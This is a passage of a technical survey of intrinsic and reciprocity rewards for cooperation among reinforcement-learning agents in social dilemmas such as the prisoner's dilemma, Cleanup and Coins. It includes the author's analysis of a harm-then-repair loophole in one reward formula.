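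In the prisoner's dilemma, the effect was smaller. Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a repeated game with a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5 and agents that remembered one round. They computed the value of each state when both players follow Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. They gave these values to one learner as its potentials and paired it with an ordinary learner.

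Over 1,000 runs, the learner's median reward per round was 2.79 with shaping and 2.78 without it. Shaping improved the bad runs. The worst quarter averaged at most 1.51 without shaping and at most 2.25 with it. Two ordinary learners cooperated in most runs here, unlike the naive pairs that Foerster and colleagues trained, possibly in part because the temptation to defect was lower.

Babes and colleagues also paired each strategy with a player that always cooperates. The shaped learner exploited this player just as the ordinary learner did, and both learners earned 3.97 per round. The player that always cooperated earned about 0.1 per round against the ordinary learner. Shaping made the learner better at reaching cooperation with a partner that adapts, but gave it no reason to avoid exploiting one that doesn't adapt.

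The method also depends on finding a good equilibrium to steer towards. With a temptation of 5, a player who defects once against Pavlov gets 5 in that round and 1 in the next before cooperation resumes, while steady cooperation would have earned 3 in each. Defecting gives a higher return because 5 + γ is greater than 3 + 3γ for any discount factor γ below 1. Babes and colleagues note that agents need to remember two rounds in that case.

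A trust score raises another difficulty, because an agent may revise its estimate of a partner during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, point out that the earlier proofs assume fixed potentials. The sum still telescopes if the amount subtracted on leaving a state equals the amount added on arrival, but the two no longer cancel if the agent has recalculated the potential in between.

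### Changing what the agent prefers

Most social rewards in MARL are not potential-based and do change the game. An early example is inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues took from a 1999 model of human behaviour by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. With *N* players, player *i*'s utility is

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_j-r_i,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_i-r_j,0).$$

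The α term penalizes an agent for having less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and the β term penalizes it for having more, which they compare to guilt. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that exploits a cooperator now receives 5 − 5β, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when β is at least 0.4. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, as with the conditional bonus, because two defectors have equal payoffs and incur no penalty.

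In Cleanup and Harvest, players earn rewards at different moments, so comparing them step by step would make little sense. Hughes and colleagues instead compare running totals of recent rewards that fade over time. This makes the penalties much larger than they look. Their strongest results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05, although that β is too small to prevent defection in the prisoner's dilemma. If the running total keeps 97.5% of its value from one step to the next, a player that is one apple ahead is penalized at every step, and its lead adds up to 1 + 0.975 + 0.975² + … = 40. At β = 0.05, the penalties eventually add up to 2, twice the apple's reward, unless the others catch up.

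In Cleanup, guilt helped but envy did not. In groups of five agents with the guilt term, two agents came to clean regularly, and the group's return was high. Cleaning is the quickest way for such an agent to reduce its penalty, because it produces apples for the others. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five was enough to preserve the apples. It did this by firing a beam that took 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's, and these fines destroyed much of what the group had gained.

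When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, its benefits disappeared in both games, which suggests that the penalty works partly as an early warning of harm that would otherwise show up much later.

In simple two-player games where a selfish agent would do nothing, agents with the guilt term gave away their own apples. Agents with the envy term pressed a button that removed a richer player's apples, although they gained nothing by it.

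Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine concern for the other player with concern for equality. For two players with positive returns, the utility is

$$u = \left(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-\alpha)R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

Here α is the weight on the agent's own return, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum that doesn't reward equality (the text wrongly gives ρ = 0 for this case). Wei and colleagues used α = 0.3, so their agents weighted the other player's return more than twice as heavily as their own. They set ρ to 0.2 in Cleanup and 0.6 in Harvest.

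They call their method "return shaping" and cite work on potential-based shaping, but it has no potential function. It replaces each agent's return with the utility above, so no terms cancel in a telescoping sum, and the equilibria can change. The table shows how this and the other rewards change a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Added reward | Both cooperate | Only you defect | Only you cooperate | Both defect | Equilibria |
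|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Both defect |
| Bonus of 3 for mutual cooperation | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Both cooperate or both defect |
| Bonus of 3 for any cooperation | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Both cooperate |
| Inequity aversion, α = 5, β = 0.05 | 3 | 4.75 | −25 | 1 | Both defect |
| Inequity aversion, α = 5, β = 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | −25 | 1 | Both cooperate or both defect |
| Altruism and fairness, α = 0.3, ρ = 0.2 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 1 | Both cooperate or both defect |
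| Altruism and fairness, α = 0.3, ρ = 0.6 | 3 | 0.67 | 2.76 | 1 | Both cooperate |

With the Cleanup setting, an agent would still slightly prefer to defect against a defector. A moderate change in one parameter, to the Harvest setting, would make it cooperate with anyone, leaving it unable to protect itself from defectors.

In a two-player version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents cleaned in nine of ten trials, compared with two of ten under inequity aversion. When agents learned from their own reward or from the average reward, one always cleaned while the other ate. The group's reward per step was 0.31 with the first method, 0.18 with the average reward and 0.14 with inequity aversion.

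In Harvest, agents with the combined preference earned 0.72 per step, while selfish agents earned 0.49. This is weak evidence because Wei and colleagues trained each method with only one random seed in this environment. They also note that their agents tend not to punish free riders.

### Setting the reward by hand or by evolution

Hughes et al. and Wei et al. chose their parameters by trying many values and keeping those that worked. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes et al., 2019) used an evolutionary algorithm instead. Each agent had a policy network, trained by reinforcement learning, and a reward network with only two hidden units, which computed an intrinsic reward from every player's recent rewards. On a slower timescale, the algorithm copied networks that had done well and made small random changes to them. There were 50 agents, and each game of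 Cleanup or Harvest had five players.

The outcome depended on whose success the algorithm selected for. When it gave each agent its own reward network, selected agents by their individual returns, and matched them at random, the networks evolved to be selfish. In Cleanup, these agents did no better than agents without a reward network, which collected nothing. In Harvest, they collected moderately more than the 400 apples that a group gets by taking every apple as fast as it can.

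Two changes produced cooperation. The first grouped agents by how cooperative they had recently been, so that cooperators mostly met other cooperators. This worked only if the agents also had reward networks. The second gave all five players in a game the same reward network and selected reward networks by the group's total return, while still selecting policies by individual return. With random matching, the second change did about as well as the hand-designed inequity aversion.

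The evolved rewards also differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough to reward an agent when other players received rewards. Harvest seemed to need a more complex function, perhaps because agents there also have to keep others from taking too much. This difference supports evolving the reward instead of using one formula for every game. But Wang and colleagues assumed that agents see each other's rewards perfectly, and selecting rewards by the group's return requires someone to have already decided to value the group.

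### Whether a self-interested owner would install it

One objection is that an intrinsic reward removes the dilemma instead of solving it. If β is 0.5, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium because the designer made it one, so we learn little from the agents' cooperation about how self-interested agents could cooperate. Hughes and colleagues make a similar complaint about training agents on the group's total reward, which they say "assumes away" the problem of how altruism emerges in individuals. They defend inequity aversion on the grounds that many people have such preferences, so the consequences are worth studying.

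That is a good answer if the aim is to explain human cooperation. If one designer controls every agent, the objection hardly matters, because the designer wants cooperation and can choose any reward that produces it. The objection matters most when agents belong to different owners. Willis and colleagues (2023) argue that intrinsic rewards "may not be rational to adopt" for self-interested agents, and that researchers often don't explain where the extra reward comes from. For example, a bonus of 3 for being exploited raises the agent's reward but gives its owner nothing to spend.

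The owners' choice can itself be written as a game. The table shows an owner's extrinsic reward per round once both agents have settled on their best replies, with both bonuses above 2.

| Your agent's added reward | Partner has none | Partner has the conditional bonus | Partner has the unconditional bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **Conditional bonus** | 1 | 3 or 1 | 3 |
| **Unconditional bonus** | 0 | 3 | 3 |

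If the only options are no bonus and the unconditional bonus, the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0. The owners face the same prisoner's dilemma that their agents did, and each does better by leaving the bonus out. Similarly, Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", and found that agents cooperated in Cleanup only when nearly the whole group had the guilt term. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) argues more generally that agents with such preferences cannot restrain partners without them.

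The conditional bonus is a better choice for the owner. It doesn't lower the owner's long-run reward against an agent with no bonus, and it may raise that reward from 1 to 3 against another agent with the same bonus. The owner would do better with a selfish agent only when the partner cooperates unconditionally, because a selfish agent could then get 5. But the table leaves out the reward lost while the agent learns what kind of partner it has. An agent that cooperates during this period gets 0 whenever the partner defects.

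Willis and colleagues (2023) propose that owners sign a contract to exchange part of their actual rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both commit to handing over slightly more than 40%, cooperation becomes the dominant strategy and each ends up with 3 instead of 1. Because the incentive consists of real payoffs, a self-interested owner has a reason to agree as long as the other owner is bound too. The drawback is that somebody has to enforce the contract.

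## Rewarding an agent for returning help and harm

A fixed bonus for cooperating leaves an agent open to exploitation. A reward for reciprocity instead gives the agent a bonus for helping a partner that has helped it and for harming one that has harmed it. Even a partner that is a naive learner then has a reason to cooperate, because how it treats the agent affects how the agent treats it later. But the designer has to measure help and harm in games where no single action is cooperative by itself, and ensure that the agent can't gain reward by doing harm and then repairing it.

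### Imitators that match a partner's niceness

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two kinds of agents together. Innovators are naive learners, while imitators also receive an intrinsic reward for treating others about as well or as badly as the innovator does.

An imitator matches the effect of the innovator's behaviour, which Eccles and colleagues call its niceness. A neural network learns two estimates of the imitator's return. One, V, takes into account only the innovator's current situation *s*, and the other, Q, also takes into account the action *a* that the innovator chose. The niceness of the action is the difference:

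$$n(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

It is positive if the action leaves the imitator better off than expected. The niceness of a whole course of behaviour is a sum in which older actions count for less:

$$N = n_t + \gamma\, n_{t-1} + \gamma^2 n_{t-2} + \dots$$

Here γ controls how quickly the imitator forgets. At the value of 0.95 that they used, an action loses half its weight in about 14 steps. The intrinsic reward is a penalty for any mismatch:

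$$r_{\text{intrinsic}} = -\,(N_{\text{imitator}} - N_{\text{innovator}})^2$$

They then rescale this penalty and multiply it by a weight, which they tuned separately for each game. (The printed formula divides the penalty by its own average. Because that average is negative, this would turn the penalty into a bonus, so they presumably divided by its average size.)

Suppose the innovator takes one of the imitator's coins in the game of Coins, which counts as a niceness of −1. If the imitator does nothing, its niceness is 0. Its penalty before rescaling is then 1 in that step and 0.90 in the next, and totals about 10 by the time the memory has faded. If the imitator instead takes one of the innovator's coins in the next step, its score is −1 and the innovator's has faded to −0.95, so the penalty drops to 0.0025.

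Because the difference is squared, an imitator is penalized as much for being nicer than the innovator as for being nastier. Two imitators that always defected against each other would incur no penalty. The innovator has to drive cooperation, by learning that when it takes coins, it soon loses some of its own. This works only if the imitator responds within the same game. Eccles and colleagues point out that an agent that copied the innovator's policy over many games would give the innovator no feedback on what it had just done.

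The network learns only from the innovator's actions but must also score the imitator's. This works only if the two agents are interchangeable, with the same possible actions, observations and payoffs, which rules out asymmetric games. In Coins, the researchers had to swap the colours in the innovator's view to meet this condition. The network's estimates are also unreliable for actions the innovator rarely takes, so the researchers added a penalty that keeps the imitator's policy close to the innovator's.

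#### What the innovators learned

For comparison, Eccles and colleagues also trained imitators with hand-written measures of niceness, such as the number of the other player's coins taken or the amount of waste cleaned. In Coins, pairs of an innovator and an imitator earned more than selfish pairs with either kind of measure. Neither kind led to the nearly perfect cooperation that Lerer and Peysakhovich had achieved with agents that switch between two policies trained in advance, one fully cooperative and one selfish. Eccles and colleagues suggest that a partner learns more easily from an abrupt switch than from a gradual adjustment. But switching requires two clearly defined policies, and Cleanup allows many ways to cooperate.

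In Cleanup, one innovator played with four imitators. The innovator periodically cleaned the river, several imitators joined it, and all of them ate the apples that grew as a result. The group earned far more than selfish agents did, and imitators that had learned their measure of niceness did nearly as well as those with a hand-written one. In Harvest, the researchers measured when the average apple was collected, as a fraction of the game's length. A steady harvest would score 0.5, but selfish groups scored 0.1. Groups with imitators also began to strip the orchard as they got faster at collecting apples, then learned restraint and recovered.

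Further experiments in Cleanup show that niceness matching was responsible. Imitators that copied the innovator's policy without the niceness reward did no better than selfish agents. Imitators that had the niceness reward but did not copy the policy produced results that varied more between runs. When the researchers took an innovator that had learned to clean and continued training several copies of it together without imitators, the copies soon stopped cleaning. The innovator had cleaned only because its partners' responses made cleaning worthwhile, not because it had acquired a lasting disposition to behave well.

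When an innovator in Coins took a coin of the wrong colour, the imitator lost 2 points, but the learned niceness network rated the action at only −0.35 on average, probably because V had already fallen. In an example that Eccles and colleagues give, moves towards the imitator's coin already have negative niceness. The negative niceness is therefore spread over the whole approach, and the network has already predicted most of the loss by the time the innovator reaches the coin. An action's measured harm thus depends on what the network had predicted beforehand, which is also true of the next method.

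### Value influence

John Zhou, Weizhe Hong and Jonathan Kao introduced agents called Reciprocators in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*. A Reciprocator tracks how much each agent has raised or lowered the other's expected return, rather than matching its partner's behaviour.

The unit of this account is value influence. Let *i* be the agent that acts and *j* the agent it affects. The value influence of *i*'s action is

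$$\text{VI}_{i \to j} = Q_j(s, a_i, a_j) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a')\, Q_j(s, a', a_j).$$

The first term is *j*'s expected return given what both agents did. The sum is the baseline, which holds *j*'s action fixed and averages *j*'s expected return over the actions *i* could have taken, weighted by each action's probability under *i*'s policy. Value influence is therefore positive when *i* treats *j* better than it usually would in that situation. Zhou and colleagues adapted value influence from an exploration bonus that rewards an agent for influence itself.

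In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose you cooperate and ignore any effect on later rounds. You get 3 if your partner cooperates and 0 if it defects. The influence of your partner's choice then depends on how often it usually cooperates:

| Partner's usual rate of cooperation | Your baseline | Influence if it cooperates | Influence if it defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | +2.7 | −0.3 |
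| 50% | 1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 90% | 2.7 | +0.3 | −2.7 |
| 100% | 3 | 0 | −3 |

The partner gets credit for cooperating only to the extent that its cooperation is unexpected. A partner that always cooperates gets no credit, and one that always defects gets no blame. With an accurate baseline, influence averages to zero over the partner's choices. If the partner cooperates 90% of the time, for example, nine cooperative rounds at +0.3 cancel one defection at −2.7. An agent can therefore use value influence to detect changes in a partner's behavior, but not to distinguish a reliably kind partner from a reliably unkind one.

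### The balance and the reciprocal reward

An agent can't always return a favour immediately, so the Reciprocator keeps a running balance B for each partner:

$$B(t) = B(t-1) + \text{influence received} - \text{influence exerted}$$

Its intrinsic reward, which Zhou and colleagues call the reciprocal reward, is the product of the earlier balance and the influence of its current action:

$$r_{\text{reciprocal}}(t) = B(t-1) \times \text{influence exerted}$$

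A positive balance means that the Reciprocator owes its partner something, so it earns reward by helping the partner and loses reward by harming it. If the balance is negative, it earns reward by harming the partner.

Suppose a partner does the Reciprocator a favour worth 2 and then has no further influence on it. The Reciprocator returns help worth 1 in each of the next three steps:

| Step | Balance before | Influence exerted | Reciprocal reward | Balance after |
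|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The agent earns a reward of 2 for returning the favour, then 1, then nothing, because the influence it exerts is subtracted from the debt. Without this subtraction, a single favour would let the agent earn rewards for helping indefinitely. Returning the whole favour in one step would have earned 2 × 2 = 4 instead of 3, so the formula gives more reward for returning more help at once.

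The third act of help is unreturned, so it leaves a balance of −1, the same as if the partner had done harm worth 1. If the Reciprocator now harms the partner by 1, it earns (−1) × (−1) = 1. Because the balance starts at zero, the Reciprocator gets no immediate reciprocal reward for helping first.

The reciprocal reward is meant to change what the partner learns. If the Reciprocator helps after receiving help, a naive partner learns that helping is followed by higher returns and helps more. This is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its behaviour to influence how another agent learns. An ordinary learner has little incentive to do this, because the benefit comes only after the partner has updated its policy, often many games later. The reciprocal reward gives the Reciprocator feedback within the current game. It also doesn't require a model of the partner's learning rule,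 as LOLA does. Foerster and colleagues used LOLA to get pairs of agents to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Reciprocators against other learners

Zhou and colleagues used the same version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma as Foerster and colleagues, in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. The table shows the average rewards when a Reciprocator faces each kind of partner, and what a naive learner gets with the same partner.

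| Partner | Reciprocator earns | Partner earns | Naive learner earns against this partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.03 | −1.06 | −1.98 |
| Another Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| LOLA | −1.05 | −1.08 | −1.52 |
| M-MAML | −1.05 | −1.13 | −1.28 |
| MFOS | −1.06 | −0.98 | −1.88 |

M-MAML and MFOS are meta-learners, meaning they train over many complete training runs to learn how learning unfolds. M-MAML learns a good starting policy, and MFOS learns to steer its partner. Against a naive learner, MFOS earned −0.65 and the naive learner earned −1.88, a difference of 1.23. Against a Reciprocator, MFOS's advantage was only 0.08, even though it had trained over thousands of runs in which its opponents started afresh.

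These results bear on whether a self-interested owner would install such a reward. A bonus for mutual cooperation helps an owner only if the partner has a similar bonus. The Reciprocator, however, scored −1.03 instead of −1.98 against a partner with no bonus, because that partner learned to cooperate. In this table, an owner never does worse with a Reciprocator than with a naive learner.

#### Why cooperation rose and fell

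In those experiments, the agents could calculate their returns exactly. When they had to learn from sampled games instead, the Reciprocator still steered a naive learner towards cooperation, but its own level of cooperation repeatedly rose and fell during training.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to competition between the two rewards. At first the reciprocal reward is strong, and the Reciprocator learns something like tit-for-tat. The naive partner responds by cooperating more predictably, so its cooperative moves have little influence. In the example above, a cooperative move is worth 1.5 from a partner that cooperates half the time and only 0.3 from one that cooperates 90% of the time. As the balance shrinks, the extrinsic reward dominates, and the Reciprocator starts to exploit its partner as a naive learner would. This harm brings negative reciprocal rewards, the partner defects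 more often, and the Reciprocator returns to cooperation.

The end of this explanation is less convincing than the beginning. When the partner unexpectedly defects, its negative influence lowers the balance, and under the formula a lower balance makes retaliation more attractive, not cooperation. Retaliation might still restore cooperation indirectly by teaching the partner not to defect.

#### Coins

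In the version of Coins used in these experiments, a player loses the usual 2 points when the other player takes their coin. This figure appears in the caption of the paper's illustration, and only this value fits the paper's statement that two players who pick up coins indiscriminately average zero. With a penalty of 1, their average would be positive.

Naive learners paired with a Reciprocator came to prefer coins of their own colour about as strongly as those paired with MFOS, but after 32,000 steps of play rather than 512,000. The Reciprocator's partners also kept collecting coins at nearly the best possible pace, whereas MFOS made its partners collect far fewer overall.

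Two Reciprocators quickly learned to leave each other's coins alone and averaged a reward of about 8 per 32 steps. Zhou and colleagues compare this with about 2 for a version of LOLA that estimates its opponent's policy from observed behaviour. They took the LOLA figure from Foerster and colleagues' paper, so differences between the two papers' versions of the game may account for part of the gap.

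#### What the method needs

A Reciprocator needs to observe a lot. In these experiments, each agent saw the complete state of the game and every player's actions and rewards. If an agent could not see its partner's rewards, it could not estimate how its own actions affected them, and it would leave any favour it failed to notice out of the balance. All the reported experiments had two players, so they did not test whether an agent can keep separate balances with several partners whose actions affect everyone at once.

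The designer also has to choose the weight of the reciprocal reward. Zhou and colleagues used 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 1 in Coins, and they acknowledge that hand-picked weights may balance steering the partner and earning reward poorly. Choosing a weight is difficult partly because the reciprocal reward multiplies two quantities measured in units of reward. If all payoffs become ten times larger, the extrinsic reward grows tenfold, but the reciprocal reward grows a hundredfold. A weight that works in one game may therefore be far too large or too small in another with the same strategic structure. Eccles and colleagues avoid this problem by rescaling their penalty, although their weights still ranged from 0.02 to 3.

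### Harming a partner in order to repair the harm

The published formulas have another consequence, which Zhou and colleagues do not discuss. The analysis that follows is not theirs.

Suppose the balance is zero and the partner has no influence on the Reciprocator. If the Reciprocator harms the partner by 1, it earns no reciprocal reward, because the balance was zero, but the balance rises to 1. If it then helps the partner by 1, it earns 1 × 1 = 1 and the balance returns to zero. The partner is no better off than before, and the Reciprocator can repeat this for as long as the game lasts. Helping first and harming afterwards earns the same amount.

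The total for any sequence of actions follows from the formula for the balance. Let *x* be the influence that the Reciprocator exerts in a step. With a passive partner, B(t) = B(t−1) − *x*. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

$$B(t-1)\,x = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[B(t-1)^2 - B(t)^2 + x^2\right].$$

The left-hand side is the reciprocal reward for one step. When we add up all the steps, the intermediate balances cancel:

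$$\text{total reciprocal reward} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[B_{\text{start}}^2 - B_{\text{end}}^2 + \sum x^2\right]$$

This gives ½(4 − 0 + 2) = 3 for the favour of 2 returned in two steps, as in the table, and ½(0 − 0 + 2) = 1 for one cycle of harm and repair.

The two squared balances act much like potential-based shaping without discounting, so a cycle adds nothing to them. The cycle's gain comes entirely from the sum of squares, which grows with every influential action, whether kind or unkind. Larger swings earn disproportionately more reward. For example, harming by 2 and then repairing by 2 earns 4.

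This could matter in the prisoner's dilemma that Zhou and colleagues used, where a Reciprocator's choice changes its partner's payoff in that round by 2. If the baseline assumes that the Reciprocator cooperates half the time, defecting has an immediate influence of −1 and cooperating has +1. With a weight of 5, each defection followed by cooperation would add 5 to the Reciprocator's total reward before discounting, while the extrinsic payoffs in a round range only from −3 to 0.

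#### What a better baseline would do

The gain shrinks if the baseline learns to predict the cycle. Influence is the difference between what the Reciprocator did and what it usually does, and if it always harms and then repairs, that pattern eventually becomes its usual behavior. If the baseline predicts half of each move, the influences shrink from −1 and +1 to −0.5 and +0.5, and the cycle earns 0.25 instead of 1. If it predicts 90%, the cycle earns 0.01.

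But the baseline has to predict which part of the cycle comes next. If it only reflects that the agent harms and helps equally often, it predicts an average effect of zero at every step, and the full gain remains. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents estimated policies separately for each possible result of the previous round, which is enough to predict a simple alternation. In Coins, the estimates depend on the current game state and the time left, so they could miss a cycle that depends on what happened several steps earlier.

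Zhou and colleagues deliberately slow their baselines' learning by training them on data from several past games and updating them only periodically. If the baseline adjusted immediately to the partner's latest behaviour, a partner's new hostility could count as normal almost at once. The delay also gives a Reciprocator time to benefit from a new cycle of its own.

These two aims need not conflict, because each direction of influence has its own baseline. The baseline for the partner's actions can stay slow, while the one for the Reciprocator's actions could be updated at every step, since it depends on the Reciprocator's own policy, which it knows exactly. The balance is already fixed when the Reciprocator chooses an action, and with an exact baseline the possible influences of that action average to zero. The expected reciprocal reward from any future step is then also zero, so the Reciprocator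 gains nothing by creating a debt now to repay later. If it already has a debt, it would still get more reward from helping than from harming, so it would still have an incentive to reciprocate. Zhou and colleagues did not try this variant.

They consider whether the reciprocal reward overwhelms the extrinsic one and makes the game purely cooperative. As evidence against this, they report that in Coins the reciprocal reward soon fell to a negligible fraction of the total reward. But by the same argument, with an accurate baseline the average reciprocal reward is close to zero however strongly it affects the choice between individual actions. A small average is therefore weak evidence that the reward had stopped influencing behaviour.

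None of the reported results shows agents learning to harm and repair. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose and fell over training, whereas a cycle of harm and repair would take place within a single game.

### A repeat test in 2026

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, independently tested Reciprocators as one of several methods to compare with their own. They first checked whether a Reciprocator could steer its opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, requiring success in at least five of eight runs. It succeeded in none with the formula in Zhou and colleagues' paper, but in all eight with the code that Zhou's team had released.

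So the published formula does not completely describe the program that worked. The analysis of harm and repair applies to the formula and may not apply to the code.

Lee and colleagues then entered the released code in a tournament with nine learning methods and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each pair played 50 matches of 20 rounds and could learn between matches. The Reciprocator averaged 1.64 per round against the others and came seventh, almost level with the naive learner. Pairs of Reciprocators cooperated much more than pairs of naive learners. When each method played a copy of itself, with scores scaled so that the best entrant got 1 and the worst got 0, the Reciprocator scored 0.62 and the naive learner 0.03.

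However, the Reciprocator did not protect itself well against other methods. All eight opponents outscored it in direct encounters, by 0.25 to 1.06 points per round. Tit-for-tat can be exploited at most one more time than it exploits its opponent, so in a 20-round match it would trail by at most 5 points, or 0.25 per round. Even the naive learner earned 1.93 per round while the Reciprocator earned 1.08, although Zhou and colleagues had found nearly equal rewards in this pairing.

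Timing may explain part of the difference. Lee and colleagues counted every match from the first, so their scores include the Reciprocator's losses while it was still learning. They also used a naive learner that learns quickly. But the Reciprocator had advantages that most of its rivals lacked. It was given its opponent's current policy and payoffs, and before each update it played 2,048 practice matches that did not count towards its score.

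The results in other games were just as mixed. In Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does, the Reciprocator came first of seven, but it beat the naive learner by only 1.56 to 1.53. In a stag hunt where mutual cooperation pays 4, it came last with 2.76, and pairs of Reciprocators also did worse than pairs of any other method. The main difficulty in a stag hunt is coordination, and a reward for returning help and harm may interfere with it.

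Their test in Coins was inconclusive. With a Reciprocator as partner, a naive learner took its own coins 62% of the time on average, above the 52% that Lee and colleagues had set as the threshold for a single run. But in one of two control runs without a Reciprocator, the figure was 53%, also above the threshold. The tournament version of Coins lasted only 16 games, while in the original experiments the effect appeared after about 25, so the Reciprocator's last place there reveals little.

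### Reciprocity by switching policies

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), each agent estimates how well its partner is doing without seeing the partner's rewards. It does this by applying its own value function with the roles reversed, which resembles the change of perspective in Eccles and colleagues' niceness network. The estimate requires both players to have the same actions and to rank the outcomes in roughly the same way, but their payoffs can differ. The method adds no reward for reciprocity.

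The agent learns two policies. The cooperative policy maximises the agent's own return plus a share of its partner's estimated return, and the defecting policy subtracts that share instead. The agent starts by cooperating and keeps a tally of how much worse off the partner's actions leave it than a cooperative partner's would have. When the tally passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps, resets the tally and returns to cooperation.

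Morri and colleagues paired this agent with one trained by PPO, a standard learning algorithm. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of 3. Two PPO agents learned to defect and earned a combined 2 per round. A PPO agent paired with the switching agent learned to cooperate, and the pair earned 5.99 out of a possible 6, even when both learned from scratch at the same time. Without the ability to switch, the cooperative agent averaged 0.7 while its PPO partner averaged 3.7.

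In a small two-player version of Cleanup, switching was less useful. The group's reward averaged 14 with two PPO agents, 16 with one PPO agent and the switching agent, and 18 with one PPO agent and an agent that always used the cooperative policy, but results varied widely between runs. The switching agent mostly punished its partner by firing a beam that put the partner out of action for five rounds, which also stopped the partner from cleaning.

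This agent gets no reward for repayment, so it has no reason to harm its partner just to repair the harm. But its designers had to choose the threshold and the length of the punishment by hand, and the partner's return still has value in itself under the cooperative policy.

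## Rewarding an agent for its influence on others

A reward for reciprocity depends on an estimate of how well the partner is doing. Other researchers have tried to produce coordination or cooperation without this estimate, by rewarding an agent for changing what others do, for predicting what others believe, or for what it could earn once others have adapted to it. None of these rewards is defined in terms of trust, and an agent can score well on each of them while treating its partner badly.

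### Influence on what others do

Jaques and colleagues reward an agent when its action changes what another agent does. The agent compares the partner's action probabilities, given what the agent actually did, with the average of those probabilities over everything the agent might have done instead. For agent *k* and partners *j*, the influence reward is

$$c_k = \sum_{j \ne k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\ \|\ p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\big], \qquad p(a_j \mid s_j) = \sum_{a'} p(a_j \mid a', s_j)\,p(a' \mid s_j).$$

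Here *s_j* is the partner's situation and *a′* runs over the agent's possible actions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero if they are identical. If the partner has only two options, and the first has probability *p* given the agent's action and *q* on average, the divergence is *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

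Suppose a partner in Cleanup walks to the apple field 90% of the time if the agent heads there and 10% of the time if the agent stands still. If the agent does each half the time, the partner's average is 50%. The agent then earns a reward of 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37 for either action, but would earn nothing if the partner ignored the agent. Averaged over many steps, the reward equals the mutual information between the agents' actions, which measures how much one agent's action reveals about the other's.

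Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in Cleanup and Harvest. In the first experiment, the influencing agents acted first, and the others saw their actions before choosing their own. The influencers needed direct access to the others' policies and could influence only agents that did not have the reward themselves. In one Cleanup run, the single influencer learned to move only when pursuing an apple. Another agent that could not see the apples could tell from these movements whether any had grown.

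The second experiment let agents send each other symbols with no preset meaning. The influence reward trained only the choice of symbols, while the agents learned their other actions from extrinsic reward. Agents trained with the influence reward used symbols more consistently than agents trained without it, whose symbols had almost no relation to what listeners did next. Listeners responded to the influence-trained agents' symbols at certain moments, though influence exceeded its average in fewer than 10% of steps.

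In the third experiment, each agent learned a model that predicted the others' next actions, and used it to calculate its own influence. Agents therefore didn't need access to each other's internal workings, and each could train independently as long as it saw the others' actions. Each agent counted only its influence on agents within view, because its predictions about the rest were less accurate.

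The table shows the group's final reward for the best settings of each method.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence calculated from a model of others | 392 | 588 |

Every version did better than ordinary learners, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The version with the weakest requirements, which uses a model of the other agents, came first in Cleanup and last of the three in Harvest. These results are averages over five runs. Jaques and colleagues excluded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because the orchard is easier to preserve with one fewer harvester. In Cleanup, the best setting for influence through actions also rewarded the influenced agents,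 so the influencer's reward may not account for the whole gain.

### Why a threat can score as well as a promise

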